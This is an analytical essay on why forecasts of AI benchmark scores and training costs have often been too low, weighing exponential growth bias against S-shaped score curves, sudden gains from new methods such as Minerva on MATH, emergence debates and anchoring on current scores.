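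The other question was how much less computation it would take to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a famous model from 2012. By 2019 researchers had reduced the requirement by a factor of 44. One team correctly calculated that, at the same pace, the factor would reach 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Those who gave higher forecasts expected that pace to continue, while those who gave median or lower forecasts assumed that it would slow. The reason given in one rationale was that such rapid improvements "usually revert to the mean".

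The superforecasters' median implied that the requirement would halve every 1.6 years. That was faster than Cotra had assumed for AI in general, but slower than the historical rate, which Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 to be a halving every nine months. Here too, the forecasters had considered an exponential and expected it to slow down. Expecting a slowdown is reasonable, since most rapid growth does slow eventually, but it would produce low forecasts for any trend that kept going.

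### Climate technology

In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

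Unless direct air capture had shrunk since 2022, a forecast of 0.32 million tonnes required at least 32-fold growth in about two years, so the people who made it could imagine steep growth. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which brought them closer to the truth on AI spending and AI benchmarks but further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. If the experts had done better on AI because they understood compounding, they should not have done worse on climate technology. A general optimism among experts about technology in their own field explains both results more simply, although the AI and climate experts were mostly different people.

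The best reply is that neither technology grew as people had hoped. Forecasters had no steady exponential growth to extend, so they probably relied on announced projects and official targets. If so, we can use their forecasts to judge whether they were too optimistic about those plans, but not whether they can extend a trend.

The reply is right, and the climate forecasts do not refute the narrow form of the bias. They do refute a broader claim often made alongside it, that forecasters are always too conservative about new technology. They also show that judging forecasts only by the technologies that succeeded can mislead. Suppose ten technologies each have an even chance of growing tenfold or not at all, and a forecaster predicts fivefold growth for every one. The forecasts will be half the actual value for the technologies that grow and five times the actual value for the rest. Anyone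 who looks only at the successes will conclude that the forecaster underestimates exponential growth.

This objection is weaker for spending on AI training, because training compute had been growing exponentially for about a decade by 2022. The forecasters had grounds to doubt that this would continue, and that doubt could justify a forecast below the trend. But the superforecasters' typical 95th percentile for 2024 was only $70 million. If costs had really been $10 million in 2022, growth of 3.5 times a year would have taken them to more than $120 million by 2024, so the typical superforecaster gave the trend at most a 5% chance of continuing.

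## Test scores that follow an S-shaped curve

Spending on training can grow exponentially for as long as a company has the money, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so any exponential growth in it ends early. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve. If AI scores follow such a curve, the argument's second premise, that people were forecasting exponentially growing quantities, is wrong for benchmarks.

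### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

y = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the share of tasks solved at time t, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k determines how steep the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

y/(1 − y) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The odds grow exponentially, by a factor of e^k every year. While the score is low, 1 − y is close to 1, so the score almost equals the odds and also grows almost exponentially. Near the top, the share of failures shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each year, so the score approaches 100% more and more slowly.

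In the earlier example, a benchmark's best score rose from 5% to 10% in a year. The odds rose from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11, so k is about 0.75 and the midpoint is just under three years away. A straight line through the two scores soon falls far below the curve.

A forecaster who draws a new line each year through the two latest scores makes smaller errors, and the direction of the errors changes halfway up:

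| Years after the 10% score | Score on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast made a year earlier | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 15% | −4 |
| 2 | 33% | 28% | −5 |
| 3 | 51% | 47% | −4 |
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 5 | 82% | 87% | +4 |
| 6 | 91% | 96% | +5 |
| 7 | 95% | 99% | +4 |

The line is too low below the midpoint, where each yearly gain is larger than the last, and too high above it, where the gains shrink. The errors average almost exactly zero over the seven years.

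### Why scores might follow this curve

The logistic curve is more than a convenient shape. METR's time horizons rest on a statistical model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a simple version of it as

log(odds of success) = α − β log₂(task length)

where α is the AI model's ability and β is the same for every AI model. At a task length equal to the 50% time horizon, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. Each doubling of the horizon therefore raises α by β, which multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor.

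Suppose that factor is 2, and consider a benchmark of one-hour tasks. A model with a 15-minute horizon would solve 20% of them. As the horizon doubles to 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, the score rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. If the doublings come at regular intervals, the same progress is exponential when measured by time horizon and logistic when measured by score.

Real tasks don't fit the formula perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Scores on a benchmark full of tasks in that range would rise unusually fast, because a model that could solve some of them would soon solve most.

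Ordinary benchmarks also provide some evidence for the S-shape. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared an S-curve with a much more flexible curve for relating training compute to the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two curves were largely similar, so the extra flexibility gained little.

### Why forecasters mostly see the bottom of the curve

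The errors in the table cancel only if people make forecasts throughout a benchmark's life, which they rarely do. Researchers build benchmarks to be hard for current models, because a test that models already pass can't measure further progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) say they wanted benchmarks that were difficult but had solutions that were easy to check. Once models catch up, researchers move on to a harder test, where scores start near the bottom of the curve again.

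METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Someone who extended every trend in a straight line would therefore look like a consistent pessimist about AI, simply because most of the questions came from the lower half of the curve. In the table, the forecasts for the first three years are about four points too low on average. The errors are much larger over longer periods. The line drawn at 10% is 26 points too low after three years.

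If this explanation is right, forecasters should overestimate scores on benchmarks that are already past the midpoint of the curve. Exponential growth bias wouldn't lead to this error. SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, fits, since the record was already above 60% when the AI Digest's respondents made forecasts that proved too high. But one benchmark can't establish the pattern, and people had other reasons to expect rapid progress on software.

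### How quickly benchmarks fill up

The faster a benchmark's scores move through the S-curve, the larger the errors of a straight-line forecast. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, many of them from the model reports of leading AI companies, and classified 29 as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference could be due to chance, but the figure for young benchmarks suggests that many stop being useful within two years.

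Their definition of saturation is broader than reaching the top of an S-curve. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, then calculate an index e^(−R²). An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. A test could therefore count as saturated with its top five models bunched together at 40%, despite plenty of room for improvement.

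The result also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index is 0.86 (high) with the square root and 0.05 (low) with the full count. When they used the full count instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the count of 29 is a loose estimate.

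Keeping the questions secret didn't appear to slow saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences between models.

### How well S-curves predict scores

If scores follow a logistic curve, a forecaster should be able to fit one to past results and use it to predict future scores. Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted curves to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the next one.

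The simplest method fitted an S-curve directly to release dates and had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the leading models. A two-step method used a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date, then an S-curve to convert that ability into a benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 points when it measured ability with a composite of other benchmark scores, and 9.5 points when it used a rating based on users' preferences between two models' answers. The largest error, 19.7 points, came from predicting the same ratings from training compute instead of release dates.

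These errors are large for short forecasts, since some test periods lasted only two months. They are also larger than the gap in the earlier example, where a straight line redrawn every year differed from the S-curve by at most about five points.

In February 2025 the same researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87% by January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, scored 80.8%, so the forecast was probably about six points too high, possibly because the curve assumed a ceiling of 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, which lowers the practical ceiling.

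The ceiling has little effect on early scores but a large effect on later ones. With a ceiling L, the logistic becomes y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Far below the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Early scores don't determine L and t₀ separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces nearly the same numbers. If the benchmark that rose from 5% to 10% had a ceiling of 50% instead of 100%, its next score would be 18% instead of 19%. Three years after the 10% score, it would be 37% instead of 51%.

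The midpoint is hard to locate even when the ceiling is known. Luck on a handful of questions could have made the earlier score 4% or 6% instead of 5%. At 4%, the forecast for the third year would be 68% and the midpoint would be 2.2 years away. At 6%, the forecast would be 37% and the midpoint would be 4 years away.

Pimpale and colleagues expected AI agents to match expert performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Even a forecaster who knows that scores follow an S-curve therefore remains very uncertain about next year's score.

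### Whether AI capability is itself on an S-curve

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, so an S-curve in time horizons would mean that AI progress itself was slowing. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that this was probably happening. They fitted a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but put that point far in the future.

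Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measure errors. METR fits its trend by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a two-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate their fit and the earlier years of doubling barely affect it.

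On that measure, the logistic curve had an error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve to minimise this error, and it has an extra parameter. They also fitted a more complicated exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case, and its error was 2,875. It could do worse than its own special case only because they fitted it to the results on individual tasks instead of to this error. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and describe continued exponential growth as plausible.

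Later results are a better test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The midpoint was therefore at roughly 1 hour 40 minutes. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint, so the ceiling was a little over three hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026, METR's estimates had reached about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

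The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model had solved most of the task set. Even the lower end is well above the ceiling. Ge and colleagues used data from an earlier version of METR's task set, so the comparison is inexact, but the change is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate also falls to half its initial value by the midpoint, so the doubling time should have been twice as long by then as at the start. Instead, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

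Accounting for measurement error is unlikely to make the June 2025 date more plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

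Ge and colleagues' other model is harder to refute. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the training that teaches them to reason step by step. The first curve's midpoint was November 2024, and the second's was June 2026. A product of staggered S-curves can keep growing for years, because one curve starts to climb as another levels off. The model's projections stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 can't distinguish between the two.

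The evidence since then is mostly against a general slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Success at software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that is harder to check.

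METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

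Ge and colleagues nevertheless kept their claim in the conference version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Their date was wrong, but their broader point still holds that a good exponential fit to past data can't guarantee that growth will continue. Their model also allows for another breakthrough to restart growth, which makes it hard to use for forecasting unless someone can predict the breakthroughs.

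Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who know nothing else about a trend should assume even odds that it will last at least as long again as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, this gives a 22% chance of ending within two years. The rule is crude, and the answer depends on when the trend began, but it discourages forecasters from assuming that a turning point is due now. The essay also cites official projections that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off too soon. Knowing about S-curves can therefore lead forecasters to predict too little growth, because they place the bend too early.

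### A version of the bias or a replacement for it

On the lower half of an S-curve, the two explanations describe the same mistake, which is extending an upward-bending curve in a straight line. Because the forecaster isn't using an exponential or a logistic formula, it makes little difference which one the scores follow.

The remedies differ, though. Someone who overcame exponential growth bias by compounding the score itself would make a slightly worse forecast than the straight line gives by the third year of the example. Compounding the odds works better, but few people would think to do that without some knowledge of statistics.

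A forecaster who followed the right S-curve would be accurate, so the curve explains a low forecast only together with a reason why the forecaster didn't follow it. The S-curve replaces the argument's second premise, that scores grow exponentially, but the third, that people extend them in straight lines, still needs evidence. If forecasters did draw straight lines, their error could reasonably be called closely related to exponential growth bias. With an S-curve, unlike an exponential, those forecasts would tend to be too low on new benchmarks and too high on old ones.

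Neither version explains why forecasters underpredicted scores on MATH, because they had no earlier rise to extend. The later scores also didn't follow a steady S-curve. The odds of success grew almost fourteenfold in the ten months to June 2022, but only 2.3-fold in the following year. At the earlier rate, the record would have reached about 96% by June 2023, but it was 69.6%.

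## Jumps in scores from new methods

A single model, Google's Minerva, raised the MATH record from 6.9% to 50.3%. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the first round of the Hypermind contest. If new methods often cause jumps like this, people could underpredict benchmark scores without misjudging exponential growth.

### The contest of August 2021

Steinhardt's research group accepted forecasts from August to the end of September 2021. Besides MATH and MMLU, the group chose Something Something v2, which tests video recognition, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model still correctly classifies images altered to fool it.

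| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The crowd's forecasts were far too low for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and both results fell outside its 90% intervals. Its forecasts were slightly low for video and slightly high for adversarial images, with both results inside the intervals.

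Some participants may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes over the contest's four years, or about $20 per person per year. The software's cap on the width of forecasts may also have made the crowd look more confident than it was.

Two other forecasts suggest that neither problem explains the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, published his own predictions, which were more pessimistic than the crowd's on both MATH and MMLU. He later called his MATH forecast "quite poor". He hadn't used the full width that the software allowed, and he thought the actual MATH score of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the software had set no limit. On MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. According to *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he still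 finished slightly above average in the 2022 round.

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a team that had won the INFER forecasting tournament in both 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. The team used different software that let its members enter any distribution. They gave the MATH record only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50% by 2026, and Google's model passed 50% four years early. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so the two forecasts may not be independent, but good pay and flexible software didn't prevent the error.

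### The shape of the crowd's forecast

We can use the crowd's forecasts for later years to check whether it was extrapolating linearly. The record score on MATH had been about 7% since early 2021, so we can treat 6.9% as the score for June 2021 and the rise from there to 12.7% as the crowd's first yearly step. The table extends that step in the three ways described earlier.

| June of | Crowd's forecast | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
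|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| 2024 | 31% | 24% | 43% | 36% |
| 2025 | 52% | 30% | 79% | 52% |

The crowd expected the yearly gains to increase from about 6 points to 8, 10 and finally 21. Its forecast for 2025 was 22 points above the straight line and almost exactly on the S-curve. If we date the 6.9% to August 2021 instead, the straight line reaches 34% by 2025 and the S-curve reaches 62%. The crowd's forecast then falls between them but still curves upwards.

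In the most often cited case, the crowd expected progress to accelerate, which contradicts the argument's third premise, that forecasters extended the quantities in roughly straight lines. But the crowd expected the acceleration much too late. The record score took ten months to reach a level that the crowd had expected to take almost four years, and OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024.

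The forecasts could also bend upward if the forecasters expected a sudden breakthrough rather than compound growth. Suppose they all expected a breakthrough that would lift the score from 10% to 60%, and gave it a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of its having arrived would be 20% after one year, 36% after two, 49% after three and 59% after four. The median forecast would stay near 10% for three years and then jump to about 60%. If people disagreed about the odds or the size of the breakthrough, the crowd's medians could follow a curve much like the one in the table. The contest didn't collect explanations, and Lifland complained that the prizes discouraged people from sharing their reasoning.

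Another question in the contest concerned the computing power used in the largest AI experiments. Lifland noted that the crowd was more confident than he was that it would keep doubling about every three and a half months, which is more than a tenfold increase every year. This suggests that the crowd was not overlooking exponential growth, although different participants may have driven the computing and benchmark forecasts.

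### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva began as PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had built in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, taking care to keep the formulas intact (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022).

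When they tested the model on MATH, they first showed it four problems with worked solutions so that it would write out its own reasoning step by step. They marked only the final answer. They also used majority voting, in which the largest model produced 64 solutions to each problem and the most common answer counted as its answer. Voting helps because correct solutions all lead to the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

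| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The record rose by 43.4 points. PaLM's largest version scored only 1.9 points above the old record, mathematical training added another 24.8, and majority voting added 16.7. The sizes of the last two gains depend on the order in which the methods were added, and Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't report how much voting would have helped PaLM without the extra training.

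Mathematical training made more difference than model size. The smallest model with this training beat the largest one without it, and with voting it scored twice the record the crowd had predicted. Size still mattered, as the final score rose from 25.4% for the smallest model to 50.3% for the largest. This comparison probably understates the effect of size, because the largest model was trained on much less of the mathematical text than the smaller ones.

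The table gives no separate share for step-by-step reasoning because the models used it for every score, but it may have contributed a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, dates the discovery of this prompting method to 2022, after the contest had closed. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit majority voting to a paper from the same year. A forecaster in August 2021 could hardly have known about either method.

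The largest contribution was easier to foresee. In 2021, other researchers trained language models on specialised text and got good results in programming. Someone could have asked what would happen if a large company did the same for mathematics. The score also appears to reflect real ability, since changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved caused no clear drop in accuracy.

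The timing of Google's result was partly luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best published score before theirs. If Google had published a day later, the contest's record would have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. That record would have understated what existing models could do. Google's researchers also tested davinci-002, a general model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. A record changes only when someone publishes a result, so a forecast for a fixed date can go from too high to much too low overnight.

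### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Scores on FrontierMath jumped even sooner after its release. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The odds of success rose about 16-fold, compared with 14-fold for MATH in 2022. OpenAI attributed o3's ability to more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, than it had used for o1.

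The size of this jump is less certain than that of Minerva's. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI had originally tested a different version, and the problem set had changed. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that it didn't explain OpenAI's access to the data when it first disclosed the partnership. Even so, a score of 10% would mean a fivefold increase in the odds within months.

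Some observers then overreacted. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes people who expected o3 to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the author's own test, o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 32% on FrontierMath when it could run code, couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. The caution was right about that model but was soon outdated, because systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

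The ARC-AGI benchmarks make it easier to separate the effect of new methods from that of more computing power. They contain visual puzzles that are new to the model but easy for people. Between 2019 and 2024, developers raised scores on most benchmarks by training larger models on more text. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this barely helped on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, so a forecaster who had predicted training compute perfectly would still have missed the rise. In March 2026, even the newest models did poorly without such reasoning.

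ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show that scores then rose sharply. Faisal (2026) gives the standard scores for November in *ARC Prize 2026*.

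| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup gives every model the same plain interface. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6's weak performance to this interface, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise the old moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A month later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that it had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30%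 to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it. The model stayed the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knew exactly how good the next model would be could still have mispredicted its score by a wide margin.

The benchmark's designers were surprised as well. They had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people do, but with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

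On the standard setup, however, the scores look more like a very steep S-curve than a single jump. Between May and 9 July, the odds of success grew about 20-fold. A forecaster who expected the odds to grow that much again over the next eight weeks would have predicted 62% for early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A straight-line forecast would have given 15%, a serious underestimate. The close match is partly luck, because nobody can measure a score of 0.43% precisely. Still, although forecasters could not have predicted the start of the rise from earlier scores, by mid-July they had a trend to extend.

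### Whether sudden gains come from the scoring

Researchers disagree about whether AI abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how tests are scored. The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On such tasks, models score close to random guessing up to a certain size and then do much better, so no one could predict the improvement by extrapolating from small models' results.

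Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these gains may look sudden only because of how they are measured. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that measures such as accuracy give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so they can jump while the probability that a model assigns to the right words rises smoothly.

Steady improvement on the individual steps of a problem can produce a sudden rise in the score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves 3% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

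Better scoring doesn't remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This smoother measure also improved noticeably only after the models' prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level.

Chance also contributes to these jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On an addition task, most of the models either learned to handle longer numbers or failed to, with few in between. If someone trains only one model of each size, a success after a failure at a smaller size looks like a breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar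 behaviour in language models with up to 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to, at a point that varied between training runs. The models in both studies are tiny by current standards, so chance may matter less for the largest ones.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother measures remove some sudden gains but leave others. This distinction has limited practical value for forecasters, because the Hypermind questions were about accuracy, even if accuracy may be misleading, and a smoother measure can only help people who have access to it.

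The debate also concerns jumps that come from making models larger, but Minerva's big gains on MATH came mainly from giving the PaLM models different training and using their answers differently. PaLM's own score rose gradually with size, from 1.5% to 4.4% to 8.8%.

### When jumps make forecasts too low

Unpredictable jumps in scores are a good reason for wide forecast distributions, but they don't by themselves explain why forecasts would be too low. Forecasters can allow for the average effect of new methods without knowing which method will come next.

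Suppose a benchmark's score rises by about 5 points in an ordinary year, but in one year out of four a new method adds another 40, so the average gain is 15 points a year. A forecaster who knows this will put the median slightly above 5, since most years bring no new method. The gain will be below that median in half of all years, a little above it in a quarter, and far above it in the remaining quarter. Even though the forecaster has made no mistake, the forecasts will be almost 10 points too low on average.

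The average size of the misses is therefore poor evidence of bias when scores can jump. Counting how often results exceed the median forecast is a better test, but the first round of the Hypermind contest provides little evidence of bias that way. Three of the four results were above the crowd's forecast, and four coin tosses produce at least three heads 31% of the time. Two results were also outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the questions independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU were not independent, so the chance would have been higher. The round is better evidence that the crowd was overconfident than that its central forecasts were biased.

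Now suppose the forecaster considers only what existing methods will achieve, and puts the median at exactly 5. The gain will exceed that in about 63% of years. Over four years, the chance that at least one new method appears is 68%, and the result will exceed the forecast about 84% of the time. This mistake makes forecasts mostly too low, and the errors get worse as the horizon gets longer. Exponential growth bias has the same effect, so finding larger misses on longer forecasts wouldn't tell us which mistake people had made. But the remedies differ, because someone who compounds perfectly from the results of existing methods will still forecast too low if new ones keep arriving.

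Forecasters can estimate the average contribution of new methods from other benchmarks. After the 2022 results, one commenter pointed to LAMBADA, a language test on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted this was hindsight. Forecasters can also extend a trend that combines many tasks, such as METR's time horizons. These kept growing while developers introduced one new method after another, so the trend already includes the average effect of new methods.

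How people revise their forecasts could also help separate the two explanations. If progress comes in jumps, a sound forecaster should lower the forecast slightly in every month without a breakthrough and raise it a lot when one arrives. A forecaster with exponential growth bias would have to raise it after almost every new result. For MATH, no new record was published in the ten months after August 2021 until the final day, so no new score could have prompted forecasters to raise their forecasts before then.

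The Hypermind forecasters allowed somewhat for new methods, since they predicted a steep rise in MATH scores even though past scores had shown no such rise. They seem to have expected a breakthrough in mathematics but underestimated the chance that it would come in the first year.

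## Anchoring on current scores and on how hard a test looks

When Steinhardt's group released MATH, someone told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what AI models could do. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that he had been somewhat worried about this himself. The Hypermind crowd's forecast of more than 50% by 2025 then surprised him, because the best model scored 6.9% and most people would score below 50%.

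One reason is based on comparing the forecast with the current score and the other on comparing it with human ability, but neither concerns how fast scores were rising. Relying too heavily on either comparison is anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting figure or first impression. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* summarises a common theory that people adjust from the starting figure until they reach a plausible estimate, and usually stop too early. The theory fits the current score better than it fits a test's difficulty for humans, which gives a forecaster an impression but no number to start from.

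### How anchoring differs from a straight line

Suppose two benchmarks both stand at 30%, and one rose by 5 points last year while the other rose by 25. Someone who extends each trend in a straight line will forecast 35% and 55%. Someone who stays close to the current score may forecast 37% for both. Someone who judges by how hard the tests look will give the lower forecast to the harder-looking one, even if its score is rising faster. A straight line underpredicts a curve that bends upwards, but unlike the other two methods, it uses the past rate of progress.

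A simple formula describes anchoring on the current score:

forecast = A + w(B − A)

A is the current score, B is what the person would have predicted without the anchor, and w is the weight on B, between 0 and 1. If A is 30%, B is 60% and w is 0.6, the forecast is 48%. If A rises by 10 points and B stays the same, the forecast rises by 10 × (1 − w) points, which is 4 in this example and can never be more than 10.

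Psychologists have found a similar error when people extend a series of numbers, with people tending to guess too low when the series is rising and too high when it is falling. Researchers model this "trend-damping" by assuming that people start from the average of the recent values and adjust too little (Kusev, van Schaik et al., 2017, *Adaptive Anchoring Model*). After scores of 10%, 20% and 30%, a straight line gives 40%, but someone who starts from the average, 20%, might adjust only to 32%.

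Unlike straight-line extrapolation, trend-damping would explain why Timmers and Wagenaar's students expected falling series to fall more slowly than they actually did. It would also lead people to forecast rising scores below the straight line, which neglect of compounding alone would not do.

### Hard for people and hard for AI

In METR's data, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so it is reasonable to use human difficulty to predict the order in which models will solve tasks. But to predict how many years they will need, a forecaster also needs a rate of progress.

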